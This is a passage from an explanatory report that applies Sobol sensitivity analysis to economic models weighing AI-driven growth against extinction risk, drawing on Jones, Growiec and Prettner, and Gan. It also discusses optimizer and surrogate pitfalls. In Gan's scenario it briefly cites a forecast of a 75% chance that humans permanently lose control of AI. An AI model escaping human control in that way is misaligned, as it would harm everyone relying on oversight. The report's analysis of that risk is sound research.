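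Below γ = 1, the richer model can return a wrong risk cutoff without warning. At γ = 0.7 and 10% growth, welfare with AI is infinite, so the cutoff should be 100%. But the welfare formula returns −200 per person because one of its denominators is negative, and the calculated cutoff is 286%. This value is finite, as SciPy requires, so only a check that every cutoff lies between 0 and 1 would catch the error.

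### When the optimizer fails

Larger models have no formula for the best choice, so a computer searches for it. Many search methods start from a guess and improve it until no small change raises welfare. They can stop at a local optimum, which is better than every nearby choice but worse than a more distant one.

The original code for Houlden's extension found local optima instead of global ones. In the model, the planner could pause AI before running it, and the hazard fell by 10% or 20% for each year of the pause. The original results favoured pausing only in some cases with low curvature. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining the error and reporting that new code had found non-zero pauses the original missed. The difference can be large. With γ = 2, a 1% discount rate, a 1% starting hazard that falls by 10% for each year of the pause, and growth of 30% with AI and 2% without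 it, the best pause in this model is more than 20 years.

If the starting hazard is raised to 5%, a search can get stuck. Suppose it begins with no pause and no use of AI. Pausing for a year changes nothing if the AI stays off afterwards, and running the AI for a few weeks at a 5% hazard lowers welfare, so the search stops. But after a 40-year pause, the hazard is 0.09%, and running the AI for six years would then raise welfare by about 0.8%.

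GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, poses a much harder search problem. It doesn't include extinction, but an economist might add an extinction hazard to this kind of growth model. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) explain in *GATE* that the planner makes five independent choices a year and the solver typically covers 160 years, so each run optimizes 800 numbers at once. Their appendix still contains a placeholder note suggesting that they explain anything they do to avoid local optima. In the documentation for the online version, Epoch AI warns that optimization problems make predictions unreliable in some parameter ranges. It advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

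A sensitivity analysis can't distinguish such errors from real effects. Suppose the solver's errors behave like random noise with a variance equal to 5% of the true output variance. In the first-order formula, the errors average out of the numerator but inflate Var(Y), so every index shrinks by about 5%. In the total-order formula, the two runs in each pair have separate errors, which add the full noise variance to every numerator. An input with no effect would get a total-order index of about 0.05, and the index of V in the safety-spending product would rise from 0.12 to 0.16. Since the first-order indices don't rise, the analyst would mistake the noise for interactions.

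Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. In Houlden's original results, the discount rate affected the decision to pause only when curvature was low. A Sobol analysis of those results would have attributed part of the variance to an interaction between curvature and discounting that was partly produced by the search method. Adding rows to the sample would have made the estimate more precise without removing this error.

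Harenberg and colleagues found that ordinary numerical error matters much less. They solved their economic model again with a far cruder approximation, and the ranking, the interactions and the direction of each effect stayed the same. They argue that errors average out if unbiased and small compared with the output's variance, but the errors from a search that repeatedly stops at zero meet neither condition.

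They also suggest discarding any set of inputs on which the solver fails to converge. In a pick-freeze design, that means dropping the whole row, including its hybrids. This is harmless if failures are rare and scattered, but if they cluster, for example where curvature and growth are both high, the remaining inputs are no longer independent and the variance can no longer be divided cleanly among them. It is better to restart the search from several points, always including the corners, and to map where the solver fails before calculating any index.

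Jones's safety-spending model avoids the problem. As spending rises, each extra dollar lowers utility by more and risk by less, so welfare has only one peak. The code can return zero if the first dollar doesn't raise welfare, and otherwise find the best share by bisection.

### Surrogate models

If one run takes a minute, 57,000 runs take about 40 days. An analyst can instead fit a surrogate, which is a fast approximation of the model, to a small number of runs and then use it in place of the model.

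Polynomial chaos is a form of regression. The analyst chooses polynomials in the inputs that are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1 under the input distributions, then estimates their coefficients by least squares. Because the polynomials are uncorrelated, the variance of the surrogate is the sum of the squared coefficients. The first-order index of X₁ is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients of polynomials in X₁ alone, divided by the sum for all of them. For the total-order index, the numerator includes every polynomial in which X₁ appears.

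For example, let Y = X₁ × X₂, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 2. Each input can be written as 1 + 0.577z, where z has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Multiplying out gives

Y = 1 + 0.577z₁ + 0.577z₂ + 0.333z₁z₂.

The squared coefficients are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, which sum to 7/9. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 3/7 and the interaction accounts for 1/7, as the product formula gives. The five-input safety-spending product expands in the same way into 32 terms, so 32 well-chosen runs would give all its indices exactly.

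Harenberg and colleagues applied polynomial chaos to a standard business cycle model with eight uncertain inputs. They estimated first-order and total-order indices from 150 runs and pair interactions from 250. They say direct simulation typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 samples for each index, which would mean 9,000 to 90,000 runs for this model. To check the fit, they predicted each run from a polynomial fitted to all the others. They also repeated the analysis with up to 500 runs and found that the first-order indices settled by about 120 runs and the pair indices by about 220.

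Of the eight inputs, only capital's share of income, the discount factor and the depreciation rate affected the ratio of capital to output. The size of fluctuations in production depended almost entirely on the size and persistence of productivity shocks. Changing one input at a time had ranked these two in opposite orders from two baselines, but the Sobol indices ranked persistence first. The household's willingness to shift consumption over time, which economists often tie to γ, had no noticeable effect on either the ratio or the fluctuations. That result doesn't apply to extinction models, where γ also determines how much there is to gain from extreme wealth.

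*Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) computes Sobol indices for five uncertainties in a model of climate change and the economy that also includes random shocks. The paper notes how many model runs the indices can require.

Gaussian processes are another common type of surrogate. They treat the output as an unknown function whose values at nearby inputs are similar. Given some runs, a Gaussian process predicts the output at any input, with a margin of error that grows with distance from those runs. The analyst can then apply pick-freeze sampling to the predictions with very little computation. Panin describes a version that draws many functions consistent with the runs and calculates the indices of each. The spread of those indices reflects the surrogate's error.

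Using a surrogate saves computation but introduces that error. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes surrogates as "adding an extra layer of uncertainty, hypotheses, and complexity". Bootstrapping the surrogate's predictions would miss this added uncertainty, because even a million evaluations of a poor approximation give the indices of the approximation rather than those of the original model.

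Kinks and jumps make the polynomial approximation worse. The best share of GDP to spend is flat at zero and then starts to rise, but a polynomial bends gradually, so it predicts negative spending in some places and too much in others. An adopt-or-stop output is even harder to fit because it jumps from 0 to 1. Panin's bound on the squared error of indices from polynomial surrogates with uniform inputs falls roughly as n^(−p/d), where n is the number of runs, d is the number of inputs and p measures smoothness. With five inputs, halving the bound takes twice as many runs if p = 5 and 32 times as many if p = 1.

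*Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models* (Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud, 2016) tested surrogates on a function with 15 inputs and a kink in each. The number of runs, n, ranged from 100 to 1,000, and every experiment was repeated 500 times. The average error of polynomial chaos fell in proportion to n^(−0.51), about the same rate as plain random sampling. The error of splines, which join straight segments and can bend sharply, fell slightly faster, in proportion to n^(−0.65).

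For extinction models, it often helps to fit the surrogate to a smooth quantity from which the kinked output is computed. An analyst could fit the surrogate to the untruncated T*, set its negative predictions to zero, and then use pick-freeze sampling on the result. This would reproduce the kink exactly except for its location, which would be approximate.

Jones's own models run fast enough that they don't need a surrogate, even though each draw requires a brief search for the spending share. Jones's simulations use 10 million runs. In a pick-freeze design, that many runs would give about 1.4 million rows, enough to estimate the first-order index of φ in the safety-spending product to within about 0.002.

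## Which inputs carry the variance in published models

A search found no published Sobol or Morris analysis of a growth-versus-extinction model, but economists have published grids, in which they solve a model for every combination of a few listed values. Because a grid includes every combination, its variance can be split exactly, without sampling error, as with the four values of T*. The economists did not calculate indices from their grids. This report calculates them from the published figures, giving each listed value equal weight.

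### Curvature, growth and mortality

Jones's first set of twelve risk cutoffs covers three values of γ, two kinds of growth and two mortality rates. Calculating the first-order index of γ takes four steps:

1. The mean of all twelve cutoffs is 0.342 and their variance is 0.0961.
2. The mean of the four cutoffs at each γ is 0.702 at γ = 1.01, 0.179 at γ = 2 and 0.145 at γ = 3.
3. These means differ from 0.342 by +0.360, −0.163 and −0.197. The squares of the differences are 0.1297, 0.0266 and 0.0388, and their average is 0.0650.
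4. Dividing 0.0650 by 0.0961 gives 0.68.

For an input with only two values, the variance of the means is the square of half the gap between the two means. The mean cutoff is 25.8% with 10% growth and 42.6% with a singularity. Half the gap is 0.084 and its square is 0.0071, which, divided by the total variance, gives growth a first-order index of 0.07. The same calculation gives 0.10 for mortality.

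| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, γ | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Mortality | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Growth | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Mortality has a slightly higher first-order index than growth but a much lower total-order index. Interactions account for 15% of the variance, and 13 of those 15 percentage points come from the interaction between γ and growth.

Replacing 10% growth with a singularity changes the cutoff far more when γ = 1.01 (near-logarithmic) than when γ = 2 or 3. The two cases with γ = 1.01 account for 99.8% of the total-order index of growth.

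Growth matters so much more in those cases because of how high the ceiling on utility is and how fast people approach it. Infinite consumption would raise utility by only a sixth of today's level at γ = 2, but to almost 18 times today's level at γ = 1.01, where the ceiling is 106.

At γ = 2, growth of 10% a year is a good substitute for a singularity because it halves the gap between utility and its ceiling every seven years. At γ = 1.01, halving the gap takes 693 years. A planner whose weight on future utility shrinks by 2% a year gives almost no weight to anything that far away, so the ceiling barely affects how the planner values 10% growth. A singularity is worth much more to this planner because it reaches the ceiling at once.

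Someone deciding what to research should therefore study γ before growth. Growth would account for 90% of the remaining variance in the grid if γ turned out to be 1.01, but less than 1% if γ turned out to be 2. In the second case, more research on whether AI could bring a singularity would barely change the answer.

### Discounting in place of growth

Jones's second set of twelve cutoffs assumes a singularity throughout and varies ρ − b, the discount rate minus the birth rate, between 1% and −0.45%. Half of these cutoffs also appear in the first set.

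| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, γ | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Mortality | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Discounting, ρ − b | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Morris's method gives the same ranking. Discounting has a small first-order index partly because its effect on the cutoff changes sign. More than two-thirds of its total-order index comes from interactions. The interaction between discounting and mortality accounts for 7% of the variance, slightly more than discounting does by itself.

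Fixing the discount rate because its first-order index is low would be a mistake. Its total-order index is about three times as high, and nearly all of that comes from cases in which AI halves mortality.

Curvature is less dominant than in the first set because it has almost no effect when the lower discount rate is combined with halved mortality. The cutoff is then above 90% at every γ.

Both sets have the same output, so their variances can also be compared directly. The variance due to mortality alone is 0.010 in the first set and 0.039 in the second, almost four times as large. Its index only about doubles, because the total variance also rises, from 0.096 to 0.174. Mortality takes the same two values in both sets, but it matters more in the second because half of those cases give the distant future much more weight.

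### The annual hazard

Jones's simpler model includes the hazard, but neither set of cutoffs does. The published results for T*, the best number of years to run the AI, cover hazards of 1% and 2% and three values of γ.

With γ limited to 1 and 2, the first-order index is 0.44 for the hazard and 0.28 for γ. Adding Jones's third value, γ = 3, reverses the order, with 0.35 for γ and 0.29 for the hazard. The interaction between them accounts for the remaining 0.35. The total-order indices are then 0.71 for γ and 0.65 for the hazard.

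The model has not changed. Listing both γ = 2 and γ = 3, where T* is similar (4.5 and 2.4 years), reduces the weight of the logarithmic case from a half to a third. This lowers the average T* at a 1% hazard from 22 years to 16 and narrows the gap with a 2% hazard, where T* is always zero. When two inputs are this close, an equally weighted grid can't establish which matters more, but it does show that neither can be ignored, because both total-order indices are well above a half with either set of γ values.

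### One grid, three outputs

Growiec and Prettner vary more values at once than Jones does. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a world in which AI makes the important decisions and growth is faster. The grid combines four values of γ (0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2), five rates of AI growth from 5% to 40%, and four discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, for 80 settings. AI does not affect mortality in any of these settings.

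For each setting, they calculate how much danger the planner would tolerate in several forms, including the probability of immediate extinction, the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, and the highest long-run annual hazard. In their preferred setting, with γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would accept a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, certain extinction after 196 years, or a hazard that levels off at about 0.009% a year.

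At γ = 0.7, AI makes welfare infinite in 17 of the 20 settings, so many outputs are undefined or trivial. The other 60 settings give the following indices, with total-order indices in brackets.

| Output | Curvature, γ | Discount rate | AI growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated immediate risk | 0.68 (0.89) | 0.06 (0.20) | 0.04 (0.13) |
| Tolerated extinction date | 0.17 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.83) | under 0.01 (under 0.01) |
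| Tolerated long-run hazard | 0.54 (0.85) | 0.06 (0.23) | 0.08 (0.28) |

The model and the 60 settings are the same in every row, but the discount rate changes from a minor input to the most important one when the output is a date.

A short calculation explains the change. When γ is above 1, rapid growth soon brings utility close to its ceiling, and welfare is then worth about the same amount each year before discounting. The years after date T therefore make up a share e^(−ρT) of total welfare. Certain extinction at T costs as much as immediate extinction with that probability, so if p* is the tolerated immediate risk, the tolerated date is about

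T = log(1/p*) / ρ.

With p* = 0.28% and ρ = 3%, this gives 5.88/0.03, or 196 years, the same as the published figure. A constant hazard h removes about h/ρ of welfare, so the tolerated hazard is roughly ρ × p*, or 0.0084% a year, close to the published 0.0088%.

Raising γ from 1.5 to 2 divides the tolerated immediate risk by more than 200, but it moves the date only from 196 years to 379 because the date depends on the logarithm of that risk. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% moves the date from 196 years to 3,567. Most of the variance in the date therefore comes from the lowest discount rate, under which the planner cares about people thousands of years from now.

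The high index of γ for immediate risk also needs caution, because it mostly reflects the difference between logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and the other two curves. The tolerated risk ranges from 5.5% to 90.7% at γ = 1, but never exceeds about 0.3% at γ = 1.5 or 0.002% at γ = 2. Growth and discounting interact with γ mainly because they have large effects on the tolerated risk under logarithmic utility and almost none, in percentage points, under the other two curves. Within the logarithmic cases, discounting accounts for 58% of the variance and growth for 40%.

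The index for γ also includes the effect of the value of life because Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, do not reset that value for each γ.

Curvature appears even more important when the grid includes γ = 0.7. The first-order index of γ rises to 0.83 if the cases in which AI makes welfare infinite count as a cutoff of 100% and the grid omits the 0.2% discount rate, at which welfare is infinite even without AI. On a logarithmic scale, with the original 60 settings, the index would be about 0.98.

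The grid also contradicts Growiec and Prettner's general statement that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. The statement holds at γ = 1, but at γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility is bounded at γ = 1.5, so patient people lose little by waiting for ordinary growth, as in Jones's cases without mortality gains.

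The assumed relationship between consumption and the hazard also matters. The long-run hazard in the table rises with consumption towards an upper limit. The paper's figures imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which puts the hazard at 90% of that limit from the start, so it behaves almost like a constant hazard. In another version, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no limit. The planner then rejects AI in all 40 settings with γ of 1.5 or 2, unless the link between consumption and the hazard is almost exactly zero. No index in the table includes the choice between versions, because each version has its own grid.

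### How robust the case for safety spending is

Growiec and Prettner describe their results as "robust to a wide variety of parameter choices", but in their conclusions they call their results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. Both statements can be true if they refer to different results. The tolerated risk is clearly sensitive to γ. The claim of robustness supports their main conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety, which rests on separate calculations.

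Those calculations measure the share of annual consumption that people would permanently give up to remove the risk from AI. They cover five growth rates and four discount rates, but only γ = 1. Growiec and Prettner consider this the cautious choice, since at a higher γ the planner would either reject AI or give up almost everything to make it safe.

Logarithmic utility makes the answer easy to check. Giving up a fixed share of consumption costs the same amount of utility at every date and every income. To avoid a probability p of immediate extinction, people would therefore accept being left with a share

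exp[ −p × (log c₀ + g/ρ) ]

of their consumption, where c₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. For a 10% risk with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, log c₀ is 10.8 and g/ρ is 10. The formula gives 12.5%, so people would give up 87.5% of consumption. Over the whole grid, the lowest figure is 69%.

The paper holds log c₀ fixed at 10.8. With logarithmic utility, log c₀ is the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at 6. Using 6 lowers the 87.5% figure to 80% and the lowest figure from 69% to 50%.

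The paper also considers a much smaller danger, a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk after 50 years, and reports that people would give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid it. The lowest figure in the grid is 12%, which falls to 7.5% if a year of life is worth 6. That is below the paper's stated minimum but still vastly more than the $50 million the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, according to an estimate the paper cites.

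High willingness to pay is therefore robust to growth, discounting and the value of life, at least with logarithmic utility. But these calculations assume that every payment eliminates the risk completely, so they don't show that society should spend that much. In Jones's 2025 model of safety spending, the best budget can be zero if spending removes too little risk. With the exact formula, the effectiveness of spending has the highest sensitivity index in the product that determines whether to spend anything. Growiec and Prettner's grids do not vary safety effectiveness.

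### The productivity of safety research

A more recent model makes safety effectiveness the central unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly hazard from AI will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. The regulator sets the deadline because a rival could otherwise take the lead. The model has no social utility function and doesn't convert risk into money, so γ plays no role.

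An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later system. Gan uses "productivity" to mean the amount of protection that safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The group judges that safety regulation would reduce this chance to 40%. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause and fits the productivity of safety research to match that reduction. At this productivity, a month of research at the company's usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

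The lowest productivity that could satisfy both promises follows from a few steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so research must reduce the hazard by a factor of 57.
2. The logarithm of 57 is 4.05. At the fitted productivity, putting all computing power into safety research lowers the logarithm of the hazard by 0.236 a month, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
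3. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.
4. Research could therefore be less productive than the fitted value by a factor of 17.2/30, or 0.57, and still finish in time.

If productivity is below 0.57 times its fitted value, no policy can fulfill both promises. At 0.57, fulfilling them would require using all computing power for safety research for the full 30 months, leaving none for developing AI.

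Gan also constructs a policy that does work at a slightly higher productivity. The company does only safety research for a year, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it can then repeat the original research with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and use the rest for safety research. With this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a suitable policy exists.

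At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the chance is about 88% at the same productivity, based on interpolation from Gan's other results, and 75% at the fitted productivity. Under the policy, customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30, and they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the smallest loss under a policy of this type would be 4.1%.

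### Gan's robustness checks

Gan's appendices repeat the analysis under other assumptions, usually changing one or two at a time, but contain no Sobol or Morris analysis. The table gives both thresholds as multiples of the productivity fitted in each version.

| Version | No policy works below | Gan's policy works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
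| Safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Only half of safety knowledge carries over to the final system | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The policy of learning first depends most on the assumption that knowledge carries over. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, the policy works only if research productivity is higher than its fitted value.

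The original level of danger appears not to matter in the last row because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to it, from 0.0492 a month at a 75% risk to 0.0037 at a 10% risk, so the required reduction is always 57-fold. The level of danger would matter a great deal if the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492. Step 1 would then give a smaller reduction, and the lower threshold would fall to about 0.35 at a full-speed risk of 25%, 0.21 at 10% and 0.11 at 5%. Gan notes that a fixed ceiling would be a much looser promise at these lower risks and does not study it.

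One exercise in the appendices is large enough to decompose. In it, Gan calculates how much each of six rules reduces the chance of catastrophe when safety research has 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times its fitted productivity. At each productivity level, Gan adjusts the danger to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, and adjusts five of the rules to use the full year of delay. The sixth rule only moves computing power from customers to safety research and causes no delay.

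| Rule | Fall in risk at a quarter of fitted productivity | Fall in risk at 1.5 times fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 15 points | 68 points |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 21 points | 66 points |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 6 points | 17 points |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | −25 points | 60 points |
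| Research must use older AI models | −12 points | 20 points |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 7 points | 41 points |

Over all 24 results, the productivity of safety research has a first-order index of 0.42 and a total-order index of 0.56. The choice of rule has nearly the same indices, 0.44 and 0.58. The two inputs call for different responses because a regulator can choose the rule today but can learn how productive safety research is only through research.

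The ceiling alone produces about half of productivity's total-order index. When safety research is weak, the company has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that people live with dangerous systems for many more months, and total risk rises. If a regulator instead required minimum shares of computing power, the size of the benefit would still be uncertain, but the rule would help at all four levels of productivity.

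The result also depends on whose risk the output measures. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a rival country that keeps racing while the leader follows a domestic rule. A ceiling then lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the probability that anyone does, because the rival can catch up while both countries have highly capable systems.

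### Comparing the inputs

The table puts all these results together, with total-order indices in brackets. A dash means that the input is fixed or absent.

| Output | γ | Growth | Mortality | Discounting | Hazard | Safety effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk cutoff, first set (Jones) | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.07 (0.21) | 0.10 (0.12) | – | – | – |
| Risk cutoff, second set (Jones) | 0.51 (0.65) | – | 0.22 (0.41) | 0.06 (0.19) | – | – |
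| Years of AI use (Jones) | 0.35 (0.71) | – | – | – | 0.29 (0.65) | – |
| Tolerated immediate risk (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.68 (0.89) | 0.04 (0.13) | – | 0.06 (0.20) | – | – |
| Tolerated extinction date (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.17 (0.45) | under 0.01 | – | 0.54 (0.83) | – | – |
| Tolerated long-run hazard (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.54 (0.85) | 0.08 (0.28) | – | 0.06 (0.23) | – | – |
| Fall in catastrophe risk (Gan) | – | – | – | – | – | 0.42 (0.56) |

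Each index in a column is a share of a different variance, so the values of 0.68 for curvature and 0.42 for safety effectiveness don't show that curvature matters more. Gan's row can't be compared with any of the others, because the model has no γ and its other varying input is a policy choice. The row for years of AI use can't be compared with the others either, because its output is a length of time and no other row varies the hazard.

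The two rows of risk cutoffs have the same output and share half their cases, but one varies growth and the other varies discounting. Their variances can be compared directly, but their indices also depend on which other inputs vary. The index for γ is 0.68 in both the first set and Growiec and Prettner's tolerated immediate risk, but the match is partly coincidental because only Jones holds today's value of life constant.

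Only Growiec and Prettner's three rows use the same model and settings, so any change in ranking among them must come from the output. No published grid varies γ, the hazard and safety effectiveness together, so their relative importance and the size of any interaction among them remain unknown.

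## How ranges and linked inputs change the ranking

Sensitivity indices depend on the probabilities assigned to the inputs as well as on the model, so small changes in those probabilities can reverse a ranking. In Jones's simpler model, when γ can be 1 or 2, it ranks below the hazard as a source of variance in T*, the best number of years to run the AI. Adding 3 as a possible value moves γ above the hazard in both the first-order and total-order rankings.

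### Why one extra value matters

T* is zero when the hazard is 2%, so it is the product of the number of years at a 1% hazard, which depends on γ, and a switch that equals 1 if the hazard is 1% and 0 if it is 2%. In a product of two independent factors, the one with the larger squared coefficient of variation, c², has the higher first-order and total indices.

The hazard switch has a c² of 1 when the two hazards are equally likely. With γ at 1 or 2, the number of years is 40 or 4.5, which gives a mean of 22.25, a variance of 315 and a c² of 0.64. Including γ = 3 adds a case of 2.4 years. The variance falls only slightly, to 298, but the mean falls to 15.6, so c² rises to 1.22 and γ now ranks above the hazard switch.

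Changing the probabilities of the existing values can also change which input ranks first. If γ is either 1 (logarithmic utility) or 2 and the two hazards are equally likely, γ ranks first when logarithmic utility has a probability between about 2% and 35%, and the hazard ranks first otherwise. If the two values of γ are equally likely instead, γ ranks first when the 1% hazard has a probability above 61%.

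The range of the hazard also affects the indices. With hazards of 0.5% and 1%, T* is 140 and 40 years at γ = 1, and 11 and 4.5 years at γ = 2. The first-order index is then 0.57 for γ and 0.24 for the hazard. With hazards of 2% and 4%, T* is zero in every case, so it has no variance and the indices are undefined.

### Leaving out logarithmic utility

The risk cutoffs change even more. Four of the twelve cutoffs in Jones's first set use γ = 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic. The table compares the first-order indices with and without those four cases.

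| | γ = 1.01, 2 or 3 | γ = 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, γ | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Mortality | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Growth | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| Variance of the cutoffs | 0.096 | 0.015 |

When near-logarithmic utility is excluded, halving mortality raises the average cutoff from 4% to 28%. Lowering γ from 3 to 2 raises it by about 3 percentage points, and replacing 10% growth with a singularity raises it by about 1 point. Curvature, the most important input when near-logarithmic utility is included, becomes one that an analyst might reasonably fix at a single value.

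Any of the three inputs can rank first, depending on the probability of near-logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01). If the remaining probability is split equally between γ = 2 and γ = 3, mortality has the highest first-order index when the probability of γ = 1.01 is below about 5%, curvature does between 5% and 83%, and growth does above 83%.

An analyst who shares Jones's preference for γ above 1 and drops the near-logarithmic cases will conclude, mostly because of that exclusion, that research should focus on whether AI would lengthen lives.

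### Treating γ as a value judgement

Some analysts may not want to give γ a probability distribution, because γ partly expresses how much society ought to value making rich people richer. They can instead fix γ at each value in turn and report the results separately.

| γ | Mean cutoff | Standard deviation | Index of growth | Index of mortality | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 70% | 25 points | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
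| 2 | 18% | 12 points | 0.01 | 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| 3 | 14% | 12 points | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

The results at each value of γ are more useful for choosing research than the combined indices. Growth is the input to study at γ = 1.01, and mortality is the one to study at γ = 2 or 3. Both have low combined indices, so a reader who saw only those could wrongly conclude that neither input matters much.

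But the indices in the table are calculated separately for each row, so they don't measure the largest source of variation, the difference between the rows' means. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the original variance of 0.096, and the average variance within the three rows accounts for the other 0.031.

The case for giving γ a probability distribution is that it is partly a fact about behaviour, so better studies could narrow its range. A government must also make one decision about AI even if it is unsure of γ, and fixing γ at 2 would hide that uncertainty.

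The argument against is that the disagreement about γ, like the one about the discount rate, is partly moral, so research could not remove all the variance that γ's index measures. Jones notes that people with different values of γ will feel very differently about using AI. A distribution of γ across a population would describe that disagreement, but few people in the population would have a cutoff near the average of 34%. In Jones's grid, 34% is about half the average cutoff at γ = 1.01 and about twice the average at γ = 2 or 3.

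A further problem is that averaging welfare across values of γ can give a much higher risk cutoff than averaging the separate cutoffs. If a singularity leaves mortality unchanged, welfare per person in Jones's units rises from 350 to 5,300 at γ = 1.01, from 325 to 350 at γ = 2, and from 317 to 325 at γ = 3. A planner who gives each γ a probability of one third and maximises average welfare would accept a risk of up to 1 − 991/5,975, or 83%, whereas the average of the three cutoffs is only 34%. The γ = 1.01 case dominates the decision because its near-logarithmic curve has such a high upper limit. If γ = 1 replaced it, the planner would accept any risk below 100%.

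Separate results are therefore the better default for γ, provided the analyst also reports how far apart they are. Both come from the same model runs, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them.

### Testing a ranking without new runs

For inputs that do get a distribution, an analyst can check whether the indices would survive a different one. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, give a method that reuses the model runs from the original analysis:

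1. Estimate the Sobol indices by pick-freeze sampling and keep all the runs.
2. Divide each input's range into intervals.
3. Calculate how much a chosen index would change if each interval became slightly more likely.
4. Raise the probability of the intervals that increase the index and lower the probability of the others. Do the reverse to find how far the index could fall.
5. Give each existing run a new weight to match the new probabilities, and recalculate every index.

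Larger changes in probability make the estimates noisier, because a few runs then receive much of the weight. Hart and Gremaud suggest accepting a change only if it raises the sampling error by at most 50%.

A test of the method used a model of how a contaminant spreads, with nine inputs that each varied uniformly within 30% of a central value. With 10,000 samples, source strength had the highest total-order index, but it fell to fifth under the distributions that minimised its index. Three other inputs had little influence under any of the distributions, so an analyst could hold them constant with more confidence.

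The method's main limitation is that it can't cover values outside the original ranges, because it has no runs there. If the original range for γ was 1 to 2, the method can't estimate the effect of γ = 3. Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with wide ranges and giving more probability to values near the best estimate.

The method also covers only distributions fairly close to the original. In one test in a companion paper, Hart and Gremaud's *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), the largest acceptable change altered probabilities by about a third before rescaling. A change of that size would move the probability of γ = 1.01 in Jones's grid from 33% to somewhere between 20% and 50%. The first-order index of γ would stay between 0.65 and 0.68, but excluding γ = 1.01 altogether reduces it to 0.02. The test is good at finding fragile rankings, but a ranking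 that passes can still depend on whether a disputed value is included in the range.

The method in the companion paper changes the joint distribution of the inputs, so it can also introduce links between them. Hart and Gremaud recommend it for analysts who assumed independence only because they didn't know how the inputs were linked. This probably applies to anyone who varies both growth and the hazard.

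### When growth and the hazard move together

Jones suspects that growth and the hazard are linked, and in the simpler model such a link can remove the effect of both inputs. Society stops the AI when v(c*) = g/h, so c*, consumption at the stopping point, depends only on the ratio of growth to the hazard. The table gives four cases at γ = 2.

| Growth, g | Hazard, h | g/h | c* (today = 1) | T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
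| 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 1.57 | 9.0 years |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 3 | 11.0 years |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 1.57 | 4.5 years |

If growth and the hazard are independent, all four cases are equally likely. Each input then has a first-order index of 0.46 for c*, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.08. If the hazard is always a tenth of the growth rate, only the cases in the first and last rows can occur. Consumption at the stopping point is the same in both, so neither input causes any variation in it.

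Total extinction risk is also the same in those two rows, at 4.4%. T* still varies, because slower growth takes longer to reach the same consumption. An analyst would therefore find that growth and the hazard matter when the reported output is years, but not when it is consumption or total risk.

Most links are looser than this. Suppose ln g and ln h each have variance s² and a correlation of r. Because ln(g/h) = ln g − ln h, its variance is

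s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

Compared with independent inputs, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 90%, and a negative correlation increases it. If both logarithms are normally distributed, the formulas in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) give each input a first-order index of (1 − r)/2 and a total-order index of (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation.

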